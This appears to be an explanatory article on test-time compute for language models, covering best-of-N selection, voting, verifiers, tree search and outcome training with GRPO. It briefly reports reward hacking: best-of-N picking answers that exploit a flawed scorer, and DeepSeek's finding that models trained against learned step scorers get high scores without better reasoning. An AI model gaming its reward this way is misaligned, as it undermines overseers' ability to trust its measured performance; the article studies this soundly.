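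When a learned scorer picks the answer, drawing more samples can make the final answer worse. Suppose a scorer is accurate except that it rates one kind of wrong answer above every right one, and the model produces that kind once in 10,000 attempts. A set of 100 samples will include such an answer about 1% of the time, but a set of 10,000 will include one about 63% of the time, and the scorer will pick it whenever it appears. The scorer would still do very well in an ordinary test, because its average error over the model's usual answers is tiny.

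Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, made this precise. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers, and let C measure how much more probable good answers would have to become. If the model gives the one good answer 10% of the time, C is 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss compared with always answering well is at most about

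C/N + ε√N

The first term falls as N grows, because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times more likely, including one the scorer overrates. With C = 10 and an ε² of 0.0001, roughly that of the scorer in the example, the sum is smallest at about 160 samples. At 10,000 samples, the second term alone reaches 1, the whole scale. Huang and colleagues also proved that this growth is real in some cases, not a product of a loose bound.

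One proposed method sets a threshold from the sampled scores and, instead of taking the top score, chooses at random among the answers above the threshold, favouring higher scores only in proportion to how far they exceed it. This limits the influence of any one freak score, and the guarantee does not worsen as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the new method kept its gains. But in the worst case, the scorer's error leaves any method that uses the same model and scorer with a loss proportional to ε√C, however much computation is available.

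This is a small, provable version of Yudkowsky's worry about strong searches for a high score. Sampling enough random answers and always keeping the top-scoring one will turn up an answer that scores well because of the scorer's flaw, even if nothing in the model is directed at fooling the scorer.

### Drawing answers in parallel or in sequence

Best-of-n and voting draw their answers independently. A model could instead see its earlier attempts and try to improve on them, which is closer to an extended chain of thought. In principle this should do at least as well, because the model can ignore the earlier attempts. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that revising in sequence had a narrow advantage, but they used a model they had trained specifically to revise its answers. Even that model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next step, so they still needed a vote or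 a scorer to choose from the sequence.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite for reasoning models without that special training. Parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling in both mathematics and coding. The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In the sequential runs, each model answered up to eight times and saw either its latest attempt or all its earlier ones. In the parallel runs, the team used a majority vote in mathematics and chose the program that passed the most tests in coding. They then tested three possible reasons for the difference.

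One possible explanation for the gap was that only the parallel runs had a vote or a set of tests to pick the final answer. Giving the sequential runs the same help narrowed the gap in coding but did not close it. On the mathematics problems, the gap remained or grew with a perfect verifier.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether long inputs confuse the model by putting up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 62.2% without the extra code and 63.2% with all 32,000 tokens. Using the full hidden tests to pick the best of eight programs generated in parallel gave 77.8% in both cases.

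The remaining explanation was that a model explores less once it has seen an answer, and the evidence for it was much stronger. Models wrote far less reasoning when earlier solutions were in view, in some cases under 2,000 tokens on average. Pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs had an average similarity of 0.88 when drawn in parallel and about 0.96 when drawn in sequence, where 1 means that an embedding model's numerical representations of the two programs point in the same direction. On one competition problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3 repeated nearly the same faulty argument and the same wrong answer, 147, in its seventh and eighth attempts. Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns associated with copying earlier text, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong.

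Sequential sampling mostly caught up with parallel sampling when the model received the error messages from every failed test, including the hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger DeepSeek model matched their parallel results, but the smaller DeepSeek model did not. That feedback is a stronger outcome signal than a user would normally have. Without it, the models had little basis for abandoning a wrong approach when they retried a problem, whereas each independent sample started afresh.

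### How much of the gain survives with voting alone

Brown and colleagues' results on competition mathematics show the largest gap between finding a right answer and recognising it. As the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best of their methods based on voting or a learned scorer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so nearly all the benefit of the extra samples depended on having an exact checker. Lucky guesses again seem to explain few of the right answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind right answers to school word problems and found that over 90% were valid, so a better scorer would usually have sound reasoning to find.

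Kim, Jang and colleagues built such a scorer in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026). Ordinary scorers judge each answer alone, but theirs is a small network that estimates the chance that each answer is right from the model's internal activations for all the sampled answers together and from how many samples agree. They compared it with voting and with single-answer scorers on the same kind of sample, 64 answers per problem from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column below gives voting's gain as a share of the multi-sequence verifier's gain.

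| Mathematics test | One answer | Vote of 64 | Best single-answer scorer | Multi-sequence verifier | Voting's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 76.1% | 66% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1% | 48.4% | 52.2% | 53.7% | 59% |
| AMC12 | 39.7% | 44.0% | 55.2% | 58.7% | 23% |
| AIME | 27.5% | 35.9% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3% | 27.9% | 33.9% | 35.4% | 32% |

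Voting alone thus kept between about a quarter and two thirds of the gain. Its share would be no larger if measured against the gain from a perfect checker. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes this comparison on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-4B scored 76.5% with one answer and 78.4% with a vote of five, and would have scored 85.2% with a perfect checker. Voting captured about a fifth of the possible gain, although that gain is overstated because a perfect checker also picks out lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

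The rest of the gain in Kim and colleagues' experiments required a verifier trained on right-or-wrong labels, but the labels covered only 14,336 answers to 224 problems. A simpler scorer did no better with twice as many problems. The verifier can hardly have learned much new mathematics from so few examples. More likely, the model's activations already contained information about whether an answer was sound, and the verifier learned from the labels how to read it. The tests covered only mathematics, and the verifier's advantage over single-answer scorers was consistent only with 16 or more samples.

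A model can also replace part of the outcome signal by comparing arguments. In Wen, Chen and colleagues' *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026), a model drew 25 solutions, then looked for the steps where they disagreed and wrote a reconciled answer. It repeated this review 25 times, without a verifier. On AIME 2024, the share of problems on which most of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were right rose from 76.7% to 90.0%. That is a gain of only four problems out of 30, and the reviews doubled the number of model calls, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the method could recover a right answer that a vote would have discarded, which fits Christiano's hope that judging candidates would be easier than inventing them. When weaker models supplied some of the solutions, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell to 83.3%, because their mistakes sometimes misled it.

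Asking a model to check its own answers does not always improve them. In Dip and colleagues' tests, rechecking every CommonsenseQA answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. On MATH-500, raising the limit on the first attempt from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens increased accuracy from 59.0% to 76.0%, largely because the lower limit had cut off unfinished reasoning. Their best scheme for rechecking selected answers reached 76.3% and used more tokens. On those problems, letting the model finish its reasoning was therefore almost as accurate as rechecking, without any selection among answers.

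These comparisons isolate the effect of selecting answers at run time, but the models' earlier training still relied on outcomes, directly or indirectly. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 are reasoning models, and the DeepSeek model in Kim and colleagues' study learned from the output of one. Voting is enough when the right answer is the model's most common one. When the right answer is rare, the program needs a scorer or a careful comparison of the arguments. When it appears only once in thousands of samples, nothing in these experiments replaced an exact checker.

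## Does tree search add more than repeated sampling?

Repeated sampling starts every attempt from the beginning, even if the last attempt went wrong only at the end. Tree search keeps promising partial solutions and extends them, which saves attempts only if the program can judge a partial solution before it is finished.

### Search in board games

The clearest evidence that tree search helps comes from AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind (2017) trained the program entirely on games against itself, starting from random play, and measured how well its network played without the tree search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. A 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds, so the 2,130-point gap, taken literally, means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

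Even without search, the network's rating was close to that of AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Training had already taught the network part of what search found, so the 2,130-point gap between playing with and without search understates how much search contributed to the program's strength.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search at run time. Jones used AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On the largest board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training computation, a model needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. At that rate, about 35 times as much training would replace a search of 64 positions.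 Jones suggests that training and search trade off so evenly because search has to improve only one decision, whereas training has to improve play in every position. But the models also used a 64-position search throughout their training, so extra training included much more search.

An agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of their games. Jones, crediting Christiano, notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. So these agents improved with computation about as fast as best-of-n would with a perfect judge. Jones thought this might be a coincidence. Other researchers have since found similar scaling with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

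### From moves to reasoning steps

Go has a fixed list of legal moves, but for written reasoning, developers must first decide what counts as a move. They usually choose a line or a short paragraph. They then need a step scorer, also called a process reward model, which takes a problem and a partial solution and rates the latest step. Some scorers estimate whether the step is valid. Others estimate how likely it is to lead to the right answer, which can give a different rating because a valid step may not help solve the problem.

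A program can combine the step scores by taking their lowest value, product, sum or average. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.7 but their product is 0.24, so a single bad step lowers the product much more than the average.

Beam search uses these scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. A program might keep four, write four continuations of each, score all 16 and keep the best four. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. It can't return to a partial solution it has dropped.

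Monte Carlo tree search can go back. Consider the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The answer is 47, because there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers belong to both groups. Suppose a model proposes two first steps:

- A: There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5.
- B: One third plus one fifth of the numbers qualify, which is 8/15 of them.

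It also proposes two ways to continue from A. A1 adds 33 and 20 to get 53. A2 adds them too, but then subtracts the 6 numbers counted twice to get 47.

If the program knows the right answer, as it does when it generates training data, it can give each finished solution +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It adds this result to the total of every step on the path. The value Q of a step is its total divided by N, the number of visits to it. At each fork, the program tries any untried step first, and otherwise takes the step with the highest

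Q + c √(ln N_parent / N)

where N_parent is the number of visits to the point where the fork begins. The second term favours steps with few visits, and c controls how strongly. With c = 1, the search might go like this:

1. The program tries A and then A1, and gets 53. Both steps receive −1.
2. It tries B and gets 53 after rounding. B receives −1.
3. A and B are tied, and the program happens to pick A. It then tries A2 and gets 47. Both A and A2 receive +1.
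4. A now rates 0 + √(ln 3 / 2) = 0.74 and B rates −1 + √(ln 3 / 1) = 0.05. The program returns to A, then to A2, and gets 47 again.

| Step | Visits | Total | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A2 | 2 | +2 | 1 |

The first attempt made A look as bad as possible, although the mistake was in A1. Later attempts corrected this. If A kept leading to 47, the program would make more than a hundred attempts before trying B again.

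On a new question the program doesn't know the answer, so it has to rely on the step scorer for the values. If the scorer gave B a high rating, the program would use most of its attempts to extend a mistake.

### How much search added in rStar-Math

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on mathematics in a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. They collected 747,000 problems with known answers. The model wrote each step in words and in Python code, and they discarded any step whose code did not run. In a typical round, they searched each problem 16 times, then trained the model to imitate the two best solutions that had reached the right answer. They also trained a step scorer. Because they found it hard to give steps exact scores, they trained it on pairs of steps, one from a path that succeeded and one from a path that failed. They then used the improved model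 and scorer in the next round of search.

The loop ran for four rounds, starting with solutions from a much larger model (236 billion parameters). The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has seven billion parameters, was tested with and without search at run time. With search, the program generated 16 solutions per problem on the AIME and AMC competitions and 8 on the other tests, and the scorer chose one.

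| Test | Base model | Trained model, no search | Trained model with search | Run-time share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 58.8% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 36% |
| College Math | 41.6% | 52.5% | 59.0% | 37% |
| OlympiadBench | 21.8% | 47.1% | 65.3% | 42% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 47% |
| AMC 2023 | 22.5% | 47.5% | 87.5% | 62% |

Search and selection at run time thus supplied between about a third and three fifths of the improvement, but we cannot tell from this how much came from the tree. Guan and colleagues also tried best-of-n with a scorer that rated only finished solutions, which reached 82.6% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME. Tree search with the step scorer did better, but that comparison changes both the scorer and the search method.

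Other results in *rStar-Math* suggest that the scorer mattered a great deal. Keeping the first round's model but replacing its scorer with the fourth round's increased accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0% on MATH and from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME. Models that differed widely in accuracy by themselves also reached similar accuracy when they used the same scorer. The scorer had learned which steps tend to lead to right answers, so its scores were a product of selection on outcomes during training.

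Tree search also produced better training examples. The base model scored 72.4% on MATH after training on randomly sampled solutions with right answers. Using a scorer for finished solutions to choose training examples from 32 samples raised this to 73.4%, and using solutions from tree search raised it to 78.4%. This comparison probably understates the effect of search, because the model that wrote the random solutions had already gone through three rounds of the loop.

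### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried both step scorers and tree search while developing its reasoning model and used neither in the final version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for abandoning step scorers. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling is too slow to scale. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to get high scores without reasoning better. DeepSeek found step scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but judged that the benefit did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

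For tree search, the team split answers into parts, searched for solutions using a learned value model, which rates partial answers, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. The number of possible continuations was a serious problem, because a language model chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of around 100,000, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from. The team limited the number of continuations at each point in the tree, but the search then sometimes got stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model was also hard to train, and the loop depends on it improving each round. The team concluded that tree search with a value model trained in advance could improve answers at run time, but that using the model's own search to improve it repeatedly remained a significant challenge.

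Guan and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by working in a narrower field. Their steps had a set form, the code roughly checked each step, and every training problem had a known final answer. DeepSeek, by contrast, wanted a method for general reasoning. Its team cautioned that their failures did not show that these methods could not work.

DeepSeek instead used outcome training to produce DeepSeek-R1. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 with a single sample per problem. The rStar-Math model of the same size scored 53.3%, even when tree search generated 64 solutions per problem. A small model can therefore do without tree search at run time if it is trained on solutions from a strong enough model, although DeepSeek-R1 was far larger and was itself trained on outcomes.

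Later work has brought tree search back into outcome training. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it to find solutions during training and tests several ways of learning from the tree. For example, when a search produced only wrong answers, training on the mistake the model was most confident about gave an average score 0.86 points higher than training on a random one. This small gain shows that failed branches can also be useful.

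### Running tree search in parallel

Tree search is slow because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, while best-of-n can run all its attempts at once. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) run several tree search attempts at once in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*. Their program counts attempts still in progress as visits so that it doesn't send every worker down the same path.

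They also stop searches that are unlikely to succeed. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, and no step can score above 1, further steps can never raise it. The program can therefore safely stop once every open branch has fallen below the score needed for acceptance. This happened in only about 5% of cases on MATH-500, so the team relaxed the rule to ignore branches with a poor first step, which rarely reached an acceptable score later.

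Kim, Lee and colleagues made tree search more practical by cutting its 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with ordinary tree search. Accuracy stayed about the same. In a separate comparison, tree search with 12 attempts used fewer tokens than beam search with eight partial solutions and was slightly more accurate. They also write that tree search with a verifier consistently beats best-of-n, but their measurements here concern speed and beam search, so they don't settle how much the tree adds to accuracy.

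### A hand-built strategy and its replacement

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared selection with further outcome training. Its system o1-ioi was a version of the reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming. OpenAI's engineers gave it an elaborate selection strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

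o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It also wrote test inputs and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It then ranked the groups using a learned scorer, the public tests and its own tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 random submissions. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The strategy therefore gained only a little over a quarter of the points that better selection could have added to the random score.

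On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, simple checks produced most of the gain from selecting among o1-ioi's programs. With its extra training but no selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and the rest of the strategy raised it to 2,214.

OpenAI's next model, o3, received more outcome training and used no hand-built strategy of clusters and test generators. It reached a Codeforces rating of 2,724 and scored 395.64 on the same IOI problems with 50 submissions each. OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The model had also learned to check its own work, sometimes by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's output with that of a faster one.

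This is good evidence that outcome training can replace a hand-built selection strategy, but o3 still relied on some selection. For Codeforces, a learned scorer ranked 1,162 samples per problem, and o3 could submit ten programs, only one of which had to pass. OpenAI published the number of correct samples for each of the 102 problems, and adding up these counts gives a rough measure of how much selection contributed.

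| How OpenAI's samples were used | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random sample | about 46 |
| Ten random samples, any of which may pass | about 62 |
| Ten samples chosen by the learned scorer | 73 |
| All 1,162 samples, with a perfect checker | 79 |

The learned scorer therefore added about 11 solved problems, and allowing ten submissions instead of one added about 16. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct, yet the scorer ranked a correct one first. The rating of 2,724 is for o3 with a good deal of selection, and OpenAI does not give a rating for o3 alone.

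Selecting from many generated programs has remained common in contests since then. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level at IOI 2025 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B by grouping and ranking a large number of programs, much as o1-ioi had. The system in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) writes 40 programs for each part of a problem in each of up to 50 rounds, for a maximum of 2,000 per part, and receives the judge's verdicts on its earlier submissions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) likewise combines outcome training with repeated correction at run time. These systems generate and compare whole programs. They mainly take from search the use of feedback on finished attempts, which does not require judging partial reasoning.

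### Proofs and constructions with an exact checker

Explicit search still contributes much of the result where a computer can check the work exactly. DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. A language model proposes proof steps, Lean accepts or rejects each one, and DeepMind trains the model further on the proofs Lean accepts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. Some took up to three days, during which it also trained on variations of the contest problems. Its result therefore came from both search and outcome training, and the contest score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

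AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches over whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The best programs become the starting points for further changes. Unlike in best-of-n, each improvement can build on an earlier one.

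AlphaEvolve does not train its language model on the problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) stresses that discovery happens entirely at run time, using abilities the model already has. The paper applies a similar method to the problem of finding the most ones that a grid of zeros and ones can contain without forming certain forbidden patterns. Such grids are hard to find, but a program can easily count their ones and check for the patterns.

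The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives some indication of how much the evolutionary part adds. One of its tasks is to fit 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The full method scored 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. A naive baseline matched the full method only with more than twice as many evaluations. With 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve, but AlphaEvolve's solutions remained better on a hexagon-packing problem.

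Which earlier programs the model saw also mattered. In part of the *CodeEvolve* tests, versions that showed the model other programs from the population beat AlphaEvolve, but versions that showed it only a program's own ancestors did not. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models explore less when they see their own earlier attempts, since a varied population gives the model something else to build on.

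Search also depends on what the model knows, because selecting on a score can do little if the model doesn't propose the right kind of change. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares evolution with and without a stage that looks up relevant research. In circle packing, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without research and to 2.981 with it, so evolution alone achieved about 90% of the gain. In predicting the properties of molecules, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without research and to 0.815 with it, so evolution alone achieved only a quarter of the gain.

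### What the successful cases have in common

| Task | What counts as a move | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Go and Hex | A legal move | Whether a move is legal, and who won |
| Proofs in Lean | A proof step | Whether each step is valid, and whether the proof is complete |
| Packing problems | A change to a program | The exact score of each finished construction |
| Contest programming | A new program | Whether it passes the available tests |
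| Written mathematics | A line or paragraph, as the developer decides | The final answer, if someone already knows it |

An exact check that takes little compute lets a program try thousands of candidates without the risk that more searching will only turn up more of the checker's mistakes. Well-defined moves let it return to an earlier position and try something else. Search also needs some sign of progress before it reaches a full solution. In packing problems the score provides this, since a slightly better arrangement scores slightly higher. Go and Lean don't provide such a score. Lean can confirm that a proof step is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion, so the program must learn to judge that from earlier successes and failures.

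Written reasoning lacks most of these advantages, and the evidence that tree search itself helps there is weak. Step scorers clearly help, and so does choosing among finished answers, but the published comparisons don't settle whether tree search beats best-of-n with the same scorer and the same amount of computation. This agrees with Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo's loop depended on a crisp criterion at the end of the search. It also limits AlphaGo's value as evidence about reasoning in general, because many of the problems amplification was meant for have no such criterion.

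## Does training on outcomes let a model solve problems it could not solve before?

Automatic checks can guide a search while a model is running, and outcome training uses them to change the model itself. Researchers agree that this training makes models much more accurate in a single attempt. They disagree about whether it also lets models solve problems they could not solve before, or mainly makes rare successes common. If it only makes rare successes common, the base model had already learned the reasoning from text, and selection on outcomes made it reliable.

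### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Most studies of this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts. A program gives each attempt a reward r, such as 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then calculates the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group as a whole:

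A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one attempt in 16 is right, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about +3.87, and each wrong one gets about −0.26.

| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
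| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, so it strongly reinforces a rare success. When all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

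GRPO assigns one advantage value to the whole attempt. It therefore reinforces a mistake that the model later corrected as much as the step that solved the problem, and it makes the sound steps in a failed attempt less likely. Over many attempts these errors partly cancel out, because sound steps appear more often in attempts that succeed.

Each group is a small outcome search, like best-of-16, but the result stays in the model's weights, so the next group starts from a slightly better model. Training can therefore eventually reach solutions that no single group of 16 would have contained at the start.

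### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero achieved

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the best-known test of outcome training without a preceding stage of imitation. DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked solutions to copy. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. Half of the reward was for a right answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. (The advantages in the table assume that all the attempts follow this format.)

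DeepSeek also penalized drift, but measured it from a copy of the model that DeepSeek updated every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift but did not force the final model to stay close to the base model.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, up from 15.6% at the start of training. Choosing its most common answer to each problem raised this to 86.7%. Its reasoning grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek added further training stages, including some imitation, and called the final model DeepSeek-R1.

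The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is compatible with either side of the dispute. If the base model had a 15.6% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and training would only have made it more reliable. If it always solved five of the 30 problems and never solved the rest, training must have added something new. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by sampling many answers to each problem, so the argument has mostly been about pass@k, even though the result depends on the choice of k.

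### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in 2025. In mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by GRPO, using six sets of problems ranging from school exercises to AIME. The base models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in science and mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts.

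Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in two models with stronger training, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, both known for good AIME results. The trained models began with a lead of up to nearly 30 points, but the base models still overtook them.

Two further results persuaded the team that the trained models were using reasoning the base models already had. First, the base models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, so a base model would sometimes write such solutions itself. Second, the team treated the base model's pass@256 as a target for the trained model's single-attempt accuracy, and all six training algorithms they compared fell well short of it, by similar amounts. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might still go beyond the base model's reasoning with longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment.

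### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@k overstates base models' ability in mathematics because it counts correct answers reached by luck. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

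Lucky guesses are a serious problem for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a 12% chance of picking the right one at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that writes varied, half-relevant arithmetic will sometimes get the right number by accident.

Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the models Yue and colleagues had used, with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The DAPO model had been trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier result, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized the solutions.

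The trained model had little or no advantage over the base model on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could find sound solutions with enough attempts. Training also did not improve results on Minerva, which includes physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems all had whole-number answers.

A language model judged the reasoning, because there was too much for people to read. The judge had only eight billion parameters and may have missed errors or rejected sound but terse arguments. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each chain of thought. They also read cases in which the base model had found the right answer but the judge had accepted none of its reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions to AIME 2024 problems that their base model rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of thought in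 five of the six clear cases. Six problems are too few to be conclusive, and for AIME 2025 the evidence favours Wen and colleagues.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, attempts with sound reasoning will have a higher advantage on average, and GRPO will make them more common. The explanation assumes the base model already produces some sound reasoning. Under it, training can also reinforce a flawed argument that happens to give the right answer.

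Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, because a program must pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the model it was trained from on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. On most versions, the trained model kept its lead with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A second model, Skywork-OR1, showed a similar lead on the latest version, all of it from the medium and hard problems. These results are better evidence of new ability than the mathematics results because they don't depend on a judge. However, the starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison measures what outcome training adds to a reasoning model rather than to a base model.

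### What ProRL gained and lost

Another possible explanation for Yue and colleagues' results is that the models trained too briefly or on tasks that were too familiar. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers tested this with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics. They reported many tasks that the trained model solved every time but the starting model never solved, however many answers they sampled.

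*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of ProRL's eight authors, retested the same models with far more samples. The team drew up to 16,384 answers per problem on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks, and 1,024 to 8,192 on other tests. They focused on puzzles that the ProRL team had identified as hard for the starting model.

Given enough attempts, both models solved every problem in nine kinds of puzzle. In a hard version of graph colouring, where neighbouring points of a network must have different colours, the trained model was right 96% of the time in a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The higher single-attempt accuracy is a large improvement for a user, but the starting model could already produce the solutions.

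On three other kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring with 20 points, the first version of the ProRL model still led the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. On others, the starting model did better when given enough attempts. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the starting model was right 4% of the time with one attempt, against 28% for the trained model, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model led by 40% to 30%.

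Wu and colleagues then compared several outcome-trained models with their starting models, problem by problem. A problem counts as gained if only the trained model solved it and lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Problems tested | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version, 1.5B | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
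| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only) | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |

Even if training had not changed the chance of solving any problem, luck would make some problems look gained and others lost, in roughly equal numbers. The differences between gains and losses for Phi-4 and OLMo 2 are small enough to be luck, but those for the other models are too large. Of the 48 problems the ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports the claim that outcome training adds more on less familiar tasks, but the model also lost 113 problems outside mathematics.

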